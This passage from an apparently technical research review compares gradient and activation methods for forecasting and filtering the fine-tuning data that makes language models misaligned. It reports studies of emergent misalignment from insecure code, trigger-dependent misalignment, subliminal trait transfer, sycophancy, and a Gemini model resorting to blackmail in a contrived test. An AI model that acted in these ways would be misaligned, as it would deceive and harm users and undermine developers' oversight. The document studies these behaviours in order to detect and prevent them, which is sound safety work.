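The first approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a plain dot product of gradients. It fails when the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, as in the earlier two-weight example where the correction turned −6 into 3. How much this matters in practice seems to depend on the data. Correcting for curvature made little difference when Paulo and colleagues filtered bad advice. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) found that removing individual tokens chosen by EK-FAC prevented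 a significant part of subliminal learning, while the other attribution methods tested helped little.

The second approximation concerns how a change learned on one text carries over to another. Both gradients pass through the activations at the trait's layer, so the chain rule gives

score = −v · M e,

where e is the training example's error signal at that layer. The matrix M, called a kernel, describes how a weight change that moves the activations on the training example also moves them on the test question. Kowal's derivation replaces M with the identity, which leaves −v · e.

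For a single linear layer, M is the input similarity, x_test · x_train, multiplied by the identity. Setting M to the identity drops this input similarity, the first factor of the gradient similarity, and treats every training example as equally relevant to every test question. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and e = (−1, −2), the simplified score is 2.2. The full score would be 1.76 for a test question with an input similarity of 0.8 and zero for one with an input similarity of zero. The approximation should fail worst when a side effect appears only in some contexts, as when insecure code is paired with a trigger, because the simplified score cannot distinguish test questions with the trigger from those without it.

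The third approximation replaces the error signal with a difference between activations:

−e ≈ a(prompt, training answer) − a(prompt, model's own answer).

The projection difference is the dot product of a trait direction v with the difference between the model's activations on the training answer and on its own answer. This activation difference stands in for the loss gradient, and would equal it up to sign if the loss were half the squared distance between the two activations. A language model's actual loss depends on the probability of each next token, so the two measures can differ. For example, a model may assign low probability to the opening of a malicious answer but high probability to the later sentences that follow from it. The prediction errors are then concentrated in the opening, while the activations may lie far along the "evil" direction throughout. A wrong answer to a mathematics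 problem can instead produce large errors at the wrong digits and hardly any movement along "evil".

The fourth approximation drops the model's own answer, which leaves the cheaper score described earlier, called the vector filter.

The derivation also shows that "activation similarity" covers two different measurements. The first compares the activations of training prompts with those of test questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues did. It captures the input factor, so it should be better at predicting where a side effect will appear. The second, the projection difference, leaves out the input factor and approximates the error factor, so it should be better at predicting which trait will change and in which direction.

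In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured something close to −v · e itself, which shows how well the score works before the third approximation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on "evil" answers and computed the cosine between −e and the "evil" direction at layer 20. Training pushed the activations towards the trait. When they forced this push to go towards or away from the trait during training, the model acquired more or less of it, as predicted.

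The size of the push was a much poorer predictor. The team compared two defences: adding the "evil" direction to the activations during training, and adding a prompt that asks for evil behaviour. The added direction reversed the push, while the prompt only reduced it to nearly zero, with a cosine of 0.0023, compared with 0.0145 for neutral prompts. Yet on the most harmful data the two defences produced similar "evil" scores, 33.3 and 31.6 out of 100, against 91.7 with no defence. Removing the push entirely did not weaken the prompt's protection, so the prompt must also work in some way that the size of the push doesn't measure.

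### Four methods on the same datasets

Kowal's team tested the two ends of the derivation, together with an ordinary influence function that uses sample answers as its target:

| Method | Approximations from the derivation | Needs the fine-tuned model | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | None, but a different target | Yes | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | None | Yes | 1,170 |
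| Projection difference | First three | No | 142 |
| Vector filter | All four | No | 57 |

The times for the first two methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is wider. Most of the extra time for the projection difference goes into generating the model's own answers.

The four half-harmless datasets covered opinions, medical advice, insecure code and school mathematics. The team removed each method's highest-scoring examples and retrained the model. They also tried removing the lowest-scoring examples instead, which should make the model worse.

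For the "evil" trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two methods that need less compute, the vector filter and the projection difference, beat the ordinary influence function on opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the test questions. They did worse than it on the mathematics data, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples and the projection difference was less reliable. The third approximation would be expected to fail in this way, because a wrong sum doesn't read as malicious.

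The other results are more favourable to the methods that need less compute. For sycophancy in the same model, the projection difference beat the influence function on every dataset and was the best method on opinions and medical advice. For both traits in Llama-3.1-8B, the influence function did worse than the methods based on a trait direction. Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are more robust when the training data is far from the test questions, but the evidence comes mainly from one trait in one model.

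The insecure-code data, the best-known cause of emergent misalignment, hardly tested the methods because there was almost no misalignment for a filter to remove. Training on the full mixture gave Qwen an "evil" score of only about 1 out of 100, and Llama did not become misaligned at all. The rankings did succeed at the opposite task, selecting data that increases misalignment. Training Qwen on only the insecure-code data ranked most influential gave a score about ten times as high as training on the full mixture.

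The gradient methods also used test answers from the fine-tuned model, and the team picked the answers that showed the trait most strongly. Of the four methods, only the projection difference and the vector filter were real forecasts here, because they used only the original model. A gradient forecast made without answers from the fine-tuned model might do considerably worse, judging by the near-random scores that Reddy and colleagues got for insecure code in untuned models.

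The crudest method, the vector filter, did best on ordinary training data. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all of the data raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in the "evil" score are small on a 100-point scale, but the reduction took little effort to achieve.

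### How far the rankings agree

The four methods ranked the examples in substantially different orders, so the approximations were not harmless. The two gradient methods had correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 with each other on three of the datasets and less on medical advice. Concept Influence uses gradients, but it generally agreed better with the projection difference than the ordinary influence function did. Some of the apparent disagreement between activations and gradients must therefore come from the choice of target, which is either a trait direction or a set of sample answers.

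Schoenegger and Roth (2026) found even less agreement in a larger comparison, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned each of seven models, with up to 8 billion weights, on five ordinary datasets, producing 35 fine-tuned models. For each one, they scored 1,000 documents with 12 methods based on gradients, the model's own activations, separate embedding models or shared words. The rankings from gradients and embeddings were essentially uncorrelated, and the pattern was similar across models and datasets.

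They also used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind, and it never exceeded 65% when one used gradients and the other used activations.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with poorly correlated rankings can still filter data equally well because they order pairs of documents the same way. Their accuracy measure is weak support for this, because they fitted the predictor separately for each test example and it could learn to reverse the order. A method that ranked every document backwards would therefore score close to 100%. Plain and curvature-corrected gradients had high accuracy but almost no average rank correlation, which could mean that they give similar orders on some test examples and opposite orders on others.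 Using one in place of the other would then be risky.

They also inspected individual examples, with more encouraging results. Gradients, final-layer activations and embeddings all tended to group safety refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cut-off date. These texts have no subject in common, so all three kinds of method can apparently detect a shared way of responding. The study did not measure true influence, though, so it shows that the rankings differ but not which are right.

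### Two more direct comparisons

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in April 2026, studies a side effect that arose naturally during preference training of the open model OLMo 2 7B. Preference training shows a model an accepted and a rejected answer to each prompt. Before this stage, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request but complied 95% of the time when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)".

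To find the cause, the researchers averaged the activation differences between the later model's harmful answers and the earlier model's refusals. They compared this direction with the difference between the accepted and rejected answers in each of 378,000 training pairs. Removing the 30,000 best matches and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, more than a gradient method or a language-model judge did. Scoring took about 12 hours on an H100, against 128 for the gradient method. When they removed the smallest number of pairs, however, the gradient method and the judge both did better. Which method works best can therefore depend on how much data a developer is willing to remove. The harmful answers came from the model after training, so all the methods were tested on attribution rather than forecasting.

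Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 pieces of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless chats. They used several methods to choose 6,000 examples to remove, then retrained on the rest:

| How they chose the examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
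| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Shift in activations during fine-tuning | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on activations | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0.0% |

Both activation methods did much better than gradients. EK-FAC removed more risky examples than the activation-shift method but left twice as much misalignment. Paulo's team had found nearly the reverse on career advice, where EK-FAC filtered better than expected from its accuracy at recognising bad examples.

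The judge's perfect result is limited evidence that it can recognise risky advice, because all the harmful examples were about finance and the harmless ones were general chat. A filter that detected only the topic could have done nearly as well.

In these tests, activation similarity needed less computation and often gave better results, but gradient similarity did better on the mathematics data and when only a small amount of data was removed. The tests don't support a general ranking, because which measure does better depends on the trait, the model and the amount removed.

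### When removing the responsible data changes nothing

All these comparisons assume that if a method finds the right examples, removing them will remove the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published in June 2026, gives strong reason to doubt this. It examines three odd behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, denying that the year is 2026, and using blackmail in a contrived test.

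The researchers trained the pretrained version of the model on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data and varied only who had written the answers. With answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still doubted the date and still blackmailed. With OLMo's original answers, which came from other models, it did neither. (Distress depended little on the source of the answers.)

They then looked for the prompts responsible for each behaviour. For date confusion, these were the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date, and for blackmail, the 540 where an answer involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for only those prompts produced the behaviour, and replacing only those answers with OLMo's removed it. But deleting those prompts and keeping Gemini's answers to the rest had almost no effect.

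Google DeepMind considers seven explanations, including mild traces of the behaviour that a filter misses and a general "Gemini" character that the model infers from the remaining answers. The experiments don't distinguish between these two. They are evidence against a single "Gemini-ness" variable, because the three behaviours responded differently, and against ordinary subliminal learning, because the teacher and student started from different weights.

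A correct score can fail a filter-and-retrain test when the training data is redundant. Suppose a dataset contains ten groups of examples, any one of which would be enough to cause a behaviour. Removing one group changes nothing, so that group appears to have no influence, even though fine-tuning on it alone would produce the full side effect. A method that scores examples one at a time and adds up the scores can't represent this kind of redundancy.

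The bad-advice examples seem redundant. Paulo's team found that a random 5% of them produced at least as much misalignment as the full dataset, which explains why deleting a random fifth made no difference. Redundancy may also help explain why methods that rank examples very differently can filter equally well, since it would matter less which examples they remove.

Swapping answers is a more sensitive test than deleting prompts, but it measures something different, because the behaviour may disappear when the new answers actively teach the model to avoid it. Goodfire found that swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the 30,000 pairs cut the harmful behaviour by 78%, while deleting the pairs cut it by 63%.

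Rosser and Lee found the same resistance to filtering in a cut-down version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning. They targeted seven behaviours, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of these, removing the 10% of examples ranked highest worked no better than removing a random 10%, whether the ranking came from gradients, activations or a judge. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet the model kept using such phrases. Deleting all the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce the model's use of bold. Training on programming problems alone brought out most of the behaviours, which suggests that fine-tuning mainly elicited an assistant character the model already had.

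Refusal was the exception, since filtering reduced it and adding the removed examples to a programming-only dataset brought it back. SafeTulu and Goodfire's filter also succeeded on refusal of harmful requests, and He and colleagues' earlier comparison of gradients with hidden states concerned the same behavior. Refusal may be unusually easy to trace to particular examples, so a method that works for it may not work for other traits.

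### An experiment that would settle the question

In each of these comparisons, the researchers already knew which trait they were interested in and looked for the training examples that caused it. A developer with a new dataset needs to know which traits fine-tuning on it will change, including those that nobody suspects. A method could perfectly rank examples by how much they contribute to "evil" and still fail to predict that the same dataset will raise sycophancy.

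The 24-trait data, which Hunter and colleagues have made public, is well suited to a direct test of the two measures. Every question comes with one reference answer that shows the trait strongly and one that shows it weakly. Before any fine-tuning, a researcher could use these pairs to build both a trait direction and a gradient target, which is the gradient of the strong answer minus that of the weak one. Both methods would then have the same information about the trait, and neither would use answers from a fine-tuned model.

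The researcher would score each of the 24 training sets against the other 23 traits, which gives 552 forecasts per model. The scores should include the projection difference, the simplified −v · e, the version with the kernel M, and the full gradient comparison. Each step from one score to the next removes or changes one part of the approximation, so a jump in accuracy at one step would show which part matters. With only 1,200 training answers in all, computing even the gradients would be feasible.

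Drift has to be subtracted from both the forecasts and the outcomes, and the system-prompt forecast has to be rescored the same way to be a fair benchmark. The most informative cases would be those where activation similarity and gradient similarity predict changes in opposite directions.

Two additions would test the algebra directly. The first is insecure code given in response to both ordinary and educational requests, where the answers are the same but the error signals differ. The projection difference should distinguish the two cases, because the model's own answers to the educational requests would also be insecure. The vector filter may not distinguish them. The second addition is insecure code with a trigger, which tests the input factor. The projection difference should give the same forecast for questions with and without the trigger, and only a method that keeps the kernel could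 forecast both correctly.

If the projection difference predicted as well as the full gradient on the 552 forecasts, developers would have little reason to compute gradients. If the gradient did better mainly because of the kernel, adding a comparison of prompt activations to the projection difference might recover most of the gain with little extra computation. If neither measure predicted better than a system prompt once drift was removed, the case for small trials would be much stronger than it is now.

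## Whether a symmetric measure can predict one-way effects

The 24 traits form 276 pairs, and each pair has two possible side effects, because training for either trait may change the other. The cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on their order, so a forecast based on it predicts the same effect in both directions. Real side effects often differ between the two directions. Krishna and colleagues found that training on code helped with maths, while training on maths slightly hurt code. Hunter and colleagues found that symmetry was a poor forecast under SFT (correlation 0.18) and a better one under reinforcement learning (0.56).

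The forecast that Hunter's team based on human psychology is also symmetric. It predicted the effects of spitefulness training on other traits well, with a correlation of 0.63, but its correlation with the effects of other training on spitefulness was −0.26.

### Steering 67 behaviours

The most detailed measurements of one-way effects come from activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and strictness in refusing requests. They built a direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They then added each direction at a middle layer, at five strengths, while the model answered 96 prompts four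 times each. A judge model scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4.

Each entry in the cross-effect matrix is the slope of B's score against the strength of steering for A. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 answers for each of three models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Between 47 and 52 of the directions, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they targeted. The remaining behaviours were used only as possible side effects.

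Between 33% and 50% of the tested effects were statistically significant, and the typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. A single contrast between longer, more helpful answers and terser ones accounted for about 64% of the variation. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Noise probably doesn't explain these results, because when the team randomly split the prompts in half, both signs reappeared in both halves for at least 95% of these pairs.

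The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in held-out effects. The best of five variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, and a developer would need the measured side effects to choose one. Cosine similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, was not positively correlated with the measured effect on refusal.

Symmetry is a fairly loose limit on such measures, although Ong and colleagues present it as a fundamental one. A symmetric forecast has to get one of the two signs wrong whenever a pair has opposite signs, but the best possible one would still get 87% to 91% of the signs right across all the pairs. The limit on predicting size is also loose. The symmetric part of the matrix holds roughly 60% of the total squared effect, although this figure is inflated because it includes each behaviour's effect on itself.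 Most of the cosine's failure must therefore come from being a poor measure even of what the two directions have in common.

### Following the push through the layers

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It needs no steered answers:

1. Let the model answer ordinary prompts without steering, and record its activations at the layer where the steering would act and at another layer four or five further on. The team used 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model.
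2. Fit a linear map W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
3. For each behaviour B, fit a linear probe r_B that estimates the judge's score for B from the later activation.
4. Forecast the effect of steering A on B as (W v_A) · r_B, where v_A is the steering direction for A.

Suppose that W leaves vectors unchanged, and that the steering directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 0.6 in either order. Suppose also that the probes are (1, −1) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Then steering A should change B by 0.5, while steering B should change A by 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. The two effects can have opposite signs because the direction that produces a behaviour need not be the one that detects it.

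The forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the plain cosine. Among the tenth of cases with the largest forecasts, the map predicted the correct sign 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

On the same test, the cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right in its own largest forecasts. The team could not distinguish the difference between the two methods from zero, so the result is not a clear win for a directional measure. The map's more certain advantages are that it ranks effects better overall and can forecast effects on behaviours that have no working steering direction.

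The map was weak at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked as most affected, only 25% to 34% were among the largest tenth of effects. Ranking behaviours only by their average change under other steering directions raised this to between 42% and 54%, but that ranking requires measured side effects, so a developer who has not measured any could not use it. Some behaviours change more easily than others. The affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%.

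All of these results depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model's scores agreed closely with these, but a human rater's ordering met the team's standard for agreement on only four of the fifteen behaviours checked.

Steering also adds the same vector at one layer for every token, whereas fine-tuning changes weights in many layers, and its effect on activations can depend on the prompt. For example, a model fine-tuned on insecure code can be misaligned only when the prompt contains a trigger. The figure of 18% to 26% therefore can't be used as an estimate for fine-tuning.

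### One-way effects in fine-tuning

The closest counterpart for fine-tuning is Siboni and Rostami's *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026). They generated eight types of task from one collection of neuroscience papers, so the types differed mainly in what the model had to do, not in subject. Each run trained a model on 6,000 examples, split equally among up to six types, and tested it on a type left out of training. They then used a regression over the runs to estimate how much training on each type helped or hurt performance on each of the others.

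In Qwen3-32B, training on definitions in place of an average task type raised accuracy by 5.3 points on questions that combine several facts. Adding those questions to the training mixture lowered accuracy on definitions by 1.9 points. The effects in the two directions differed significantly in 14 of the 28 pairs of task types in this model and in 13 in a Mistral model. They had clearly opposite signs in 3 and 4 pairs, respectively. Because the number of training examples was fixed, adding one type meant removing examples of others, so some of the harm may come from that removal.

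Siboni and Rostami also chose training tasks by how similar their text was to the target task. In four of eight cases, the chosen mixture included the most harmful type available. Similar tasks can interfere with each other, and a similarity ranking does not distinguish those that interfere from those that help.

Even so, opposite signs were much less common than differences in size. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on one combination of task and language at a time, across 11 languages and four benchmarks. They found a related pattern, in which some targets consistently gained from many kinds of training while others stayed relatively isolated. A forecaster could correct for this by multiplying a symmetric similarity by a separate estimate of how easily training changes each target.

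### Which measures are symmetric

| Measure | Can the two directions differ in size? | Can they differ in sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between trait directions | No | No |
| Dot product of two loss gradients | No | No |
| Influence function with a loss as its target | No | No |
| Influence function with another target | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient of the target compared with Adam's update | Yes | Yes |
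| Task affinity | Yes | Yes, through curvature |
| Projection difference | Yes | Yes, for some datasets |

Gradient similarity at the starting weights is symmetric, like the cosine between trait directions, so it can't predict one-way effects. To first order, a step on A changes B's loss by as much as a step on B changes A's. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, checked this by training on one example at a time and measuring the loss on others. The effects of A on B and of B on A roughly matched in a small image network but generally differed in Phi-3, a language model with 3.8 billion weights.

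The optimiser may be one reason for such differences. According to *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022), Adam behaves early in fine-tuning much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. In the earlier example, A has gradient (3, 4) and another behaviour has gradient (−3, 2.5). A plain step on either one lowers the other's loss by 0.01. With the same gradients, Adam's first step on A raises the other behaviour's loss by 0.005, but its first step on the other behaviour moves the first weight up and the second down, which lowers A's loss by 0.01.

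A gradient forecast can account for this by comparing the target's gradient with the update that Adam would actually make. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to select training data. Adam's update depends on running averages of past gradients, so *LESS* first trains the model briefly on a random 5% of the data. The forecast therefore requires some training, but far less than the full run.

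An influence function with a loss as its target is also symmetric, because multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives the same result in either order. The symmetry disappears when the target is something other than the loss on the training answers. One such target is the loss on answers that show a trait strongly minus the loss on answers that show it weakly. Suppose the strong answers have gradients (3, 4) for A and (1, 2) for B, and the weak answers have (1, 3) for A and (2, 3) for B. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the Hessian. Training on A's strong answers gives

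(3, 4) · [(1, 2) − (2, 3)] = −7,

so B's strong answers become less likely relative to its weak ones. Training on B's strong answers gives

(1, 2) · [(3, 4) − (1, 3)] = 4,

so A's become relatively more likely. A plain dot product with the same targets would give the same result, so developers can avoid the symmetry problem without computing any curvature. Changing how the score is scaled does not help as much. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) divides each influence score by the size of the training example's gradient, which can make the two directions differ in size but never in sign.

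Fifty and colleagues describe task affinity as an asymmetric measure. They compute it by taking a trial step on one task and dividing the change in the target task's loss by that loss. The division affects only the size of the result. The sign can differ between the two directions because the step is longer for the task with the longer gradient, and curvature matters more for long steps. In the example with gradients (3, 4) and (−3, 2.5), suppose both losses have a curvature of 10 along the step. The step on A then raises the other loss by 0.0025, while the step on the other behaviour lowers A's loss by about 0.0024. A newer version, in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026), replaces the trial step with a dot product between one task's update and the other's gradient. This leaves out curvature, so with plain gradient descent the two directions can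 differ only in size.

The projection difference compares a dataset for A with a trait direction for B, while the reverse forecast compares a dataset for B with a trait direction for A. The two forecasts need not agree, but they may. Suppose the training answers in each dataset differ from the model's own answers exactly along that dataset's trait direction. Each forecast is then the cosine between the two trait directions multiplied by the length of the dataset's difference. The forecasts always have the same sign because they share the cosine, but their sizes can differ. With a cosine of 0.6 and lengths of 5 for A and 2 for B, the forecast from A to B is 3.0 and the reverse is 1.2.

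The 24-trait data may be close to this case, because its training answers were written to show the trait that the direction describes. Its projection differences could then miss many of the opposite signs. The measure should have a larger advantage on data such as insecure code, whose answers do not simply display a trait.

### Other causes of one-way effects

Some asymmetry comes from how researchers measure traits. If a model already shows trait A about as strongly as the test can record, training for B cannot visibly raise A, though training for A's opposite might change B a lot. To allow for this in their symmetry test, Hunter and colleagues left out cases where more than half of A's original scores were within five points of either end of the scale and the reverse effect was close to zero. For seven traits, they also had SFT runs that weakened the trait, and they used these where the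 reverse effect was negative. Symmetry still predicted SFT effects poorly. In the steering study, adding information about how much room each behaviour had to move did not improve the forecasts and sometimes made them worse.

The scale used to measure change also matters. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model trains on data with no intended preference, the probabilities of animals it already favoured fluctuate more (correlations of 0.83 and 0.87). This is partly arithmetic, because the same change in log-odds that raises a probability from 20% to 27% raises one of 0.1% only to 0.15%. Hunter's logarithmic scale removes much of this effect, whereas comparing raw percentages would make rare traits look unresponsive.

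Unequal gradient sizes can create one-way effects even when the dot product predicts the effect of each step exactly. Developers usually train until the model has learned the intended behaviour, not for a fixed number of steps. Suppose A's gradient is (3, 4), B's is (1, 2) and neither changes during training. With a learning rate of η = 0.01, one step on A lowers A's own loss by 0.25 and B's by 0.11. Lowering B's own loss by 0.25 takes five steps on B, which lower A's loss by 0.55. Training on B therefore has five times as large a side effect as training on A, though both side effects have the same sign.

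The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning suggests another cause. Both methods involved the same traits and the same limits on the scale, so those limits alone can't easily explain why symmetry worked so much better for reinforcement learning. In SFT, the written answers may have taught more than the intended trait, so an apparent effect of narcissism on honesty could partly be an effect of those particular answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and the reward depended only on the trait. This explanation is plausible, but Hunter's team did not test it.

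### Separating the causes

A series of measurements on the same pairs of traits could show which causes matter, by adding or removing one at a time:

1. Take one very small step of plain gradient descent on A's answers and measure the loss on B's, then do the reverse. The two changes should match. If they don't, the step is too large or the measurement is too noisy.
2. Repeat the step with Adam, and then with a realistic step size. Any new difference comes first from the optimiser and then mainly from curvature.
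3. Train fully in both directions, and compare the runs at points where each has lowered its own loss by the same amount. This removes the simplest effect of unequal gradient sizes.
4. Measure behaviour on a logarithmic scale, subtract the drift found in control runs, and include runs that weaken each trait. One-way effects that disappear at this stage came from drift or from the ends of the scale.
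5. Repeat the training with answers written by a different model. Effects that change sign belong to the answers and not to the trait.

The third stage needs several measurements during training because the difference between directions can change. In their subliminal-learning experiments, Tang and colleagues compared transfer in both directions between pairs of models for up to 25,000 steps. Usually transfer stayed stronger in the same direction and the gap grew, but for one pair the stronger direction switched between 6,250 and 12,500 steps.

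If most of the remaining differences were in size, a symmetric similarity combined with an estimate of how easily each trait changes would probably be good enough. If many effects still had opposite signs after all five stages, developers would need a measure that distinguishes the behaviour they train from the behaviour they worry about.

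## Whether a measurement taken before training holds until its end

The switch in direction that Tang's team saw after thousands of training steps would have been hard to predict from the starting model, which is all a forecaster has. Both similarity measurements can become outdated during fine-tuning, because each step moves the weights to a point where the gradient is different, and training may change which direction in activation space carries a trait.

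A gradient forecast grows with the number of steps and the learning rate. The projection difference depends on neither, so it is the same for a run of eight steps as for a run of forty.

### Misalignment that appears after the task is learned

That difference matters for insecure code, because the misalignment usually appears late. Schreiber and Goldstein saved eight checkpoints during each 40-step run and tested each one on 240 unfinished sentences, such as the one about betrayal quoted earlier. They looked for the latest checkpoint at which the insecure-code model did not score significantly worse than its secure-code counterpart. Two open models became misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one. The table covers those seven runs.

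| Model | Last safe step | Share of the coding behaviour learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |

The gradient at step zero mostly describes how to learn to write insecure code. In these runs, the models had learned 93% of that behaviour, on average, before misalignment became visible.

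This doesn't necessarily make the step-zero gradient useless. Suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and the loss on the narrow task is

5(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)².

Suppose also that a harmful behaviour depends only on the second weight and has the constant gradient (0, −1). At the start, the task's gradient is (−10, −1), so its cosine with the harmful gradient is 0.10 and their dot product is 1. One step with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (1, 0.1), which removes 93% of the task's loss but moves the second weight only a tenth of the way to its final value. The task's gradient is now (0, −0.9), which points in exactly the same direction as the harmful gradient, and nine tenths of the side effect is still to come.

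The dot product at step zero forecasts this side effect fairly well. It implies that the harmful behaviour's loss will fall by 1.0 over ten steps, and the actual fall is 0.65. The cosine is 0.10, which a forecaster would probably have dismissed.

A gradient forecast can therefore still work when misalignment appears late, provided that training pushes the model weakly in the same direction from the start and the test detects the effect only later. But if the push is absent at first, or points the other way, no calculation at step zero can work. Reddy's results for insecure code suggest this second case, because the AUC rose during fine-tuning and started below 0.5 in Mistral. Schreiber and Goldstein measured behaviour at their checkpoints, not gradients, so their results can't show which case is right.

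Their "safe" checkpoints may not all have been safe either. A small real difference can fail to reach statistical significance, and some changes appear only under adversarial prompts. When the team used such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, while the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code version. Qwen3-235B had evidently changed before the ordinary test detected it. Similarly, Wang's toxic persona feature became more active before the misalignment score rose.

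Other side effects of the same data appear at different points in training. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell roughly in step with how much insecure coding the models had learned. The average correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.07 for the alignment test. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, truthfulness had already dropped when the model had learned 5.9% of the coding behaviour.

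Training on reckless medical advice also made models misaligned quickly. All 12 models in that experiment became misaligned, on average after learning only 38.6% of the intended behaviour, and no stopping point prevented this while keeping 90% of that behaviour. If early effects are easier to forecast from early gradients, gradient similarity should forecast misalignment better for medical advice than for insecure code. This inference would be fairly easy to test, and it fits Reddy's suggestion that the route from insecure code to malice is unusually indirect.

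The side effects a forecast has to predict depend on when training stops. Training on insecure code is harmless to DeepSeek-V3.1 at step 8, by the ordinary test, but harmful at step 40, so the dataset can't be labeled simply "safe" or "risky". A developer who plans to stop once the model has learned the task needs a forecast for a short run, where the first-order formula is most reliable. A developer using the projection difference would have to calibrate it separately for each run length.

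Lowering the learning rate had a similar effect to stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o at 0.03 times the default rate, which kept 97.7% of its task performance and removed 76.5% of the misalignment. A forecast that multiplied the starting gradients by the learning rate would have predicted that task learning and misalignment would both shrink by 97%. This forecast is wrong because the model finishes learning the task long before the end of a normal run, as in the two-weight example.

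### Stable activations and drifting features

Activations can look almost unchanged by fine-tuning. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained separate copies of the chat model Gemma 3 1B on four ordinary tasks. Three used 2,000 examples each: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K) and refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak). The fourth, calling software tools, used only 50. Chopra paused the longer runs every 400 examples to run held-out texts from the same task through the model and compare its activations with the original model's. Chopra also compared the two models' features, using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original.

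The table gives cosine similarities at the end of training. Layer 7 is early in this 26-layer model and layer 22 is late.

| Task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

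Two vectors with a high cosine can still differ noticeably. If they have equal length, they differ by about 9% of that length at a cosine of 0.996 and by 28% at 0.960. A few large entries can also keep the cosine high when smaller ones change. If an activation goes from (100, 5) to (100, −5), the cosine between the two is 0.995, but a trait that depends on the second entry has reversed.

The feature figures, by contrast, probably overstate the drift. Each feature in Chopra's autoencoder has a threshold below which it counts as zero, so a tiny change in an activation can switch a feature on or off. The autoencoder may also describe the tuned model less accurately than it describes the original. A random change of the same size would switch some features too, so comparing its effect with that of training would show how much of the drift is specific to training.

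Most of the drift in the GSM8K run came early. Feature similarity at layer 22 had dropped to 0.793 after 400 examples and fell only to 0.708 by the end. Training on insecure code, by contrast, mostly changed the model's answers late in the run. Internal changes may therefore come before visible ones, although the two studies used very different models and data.

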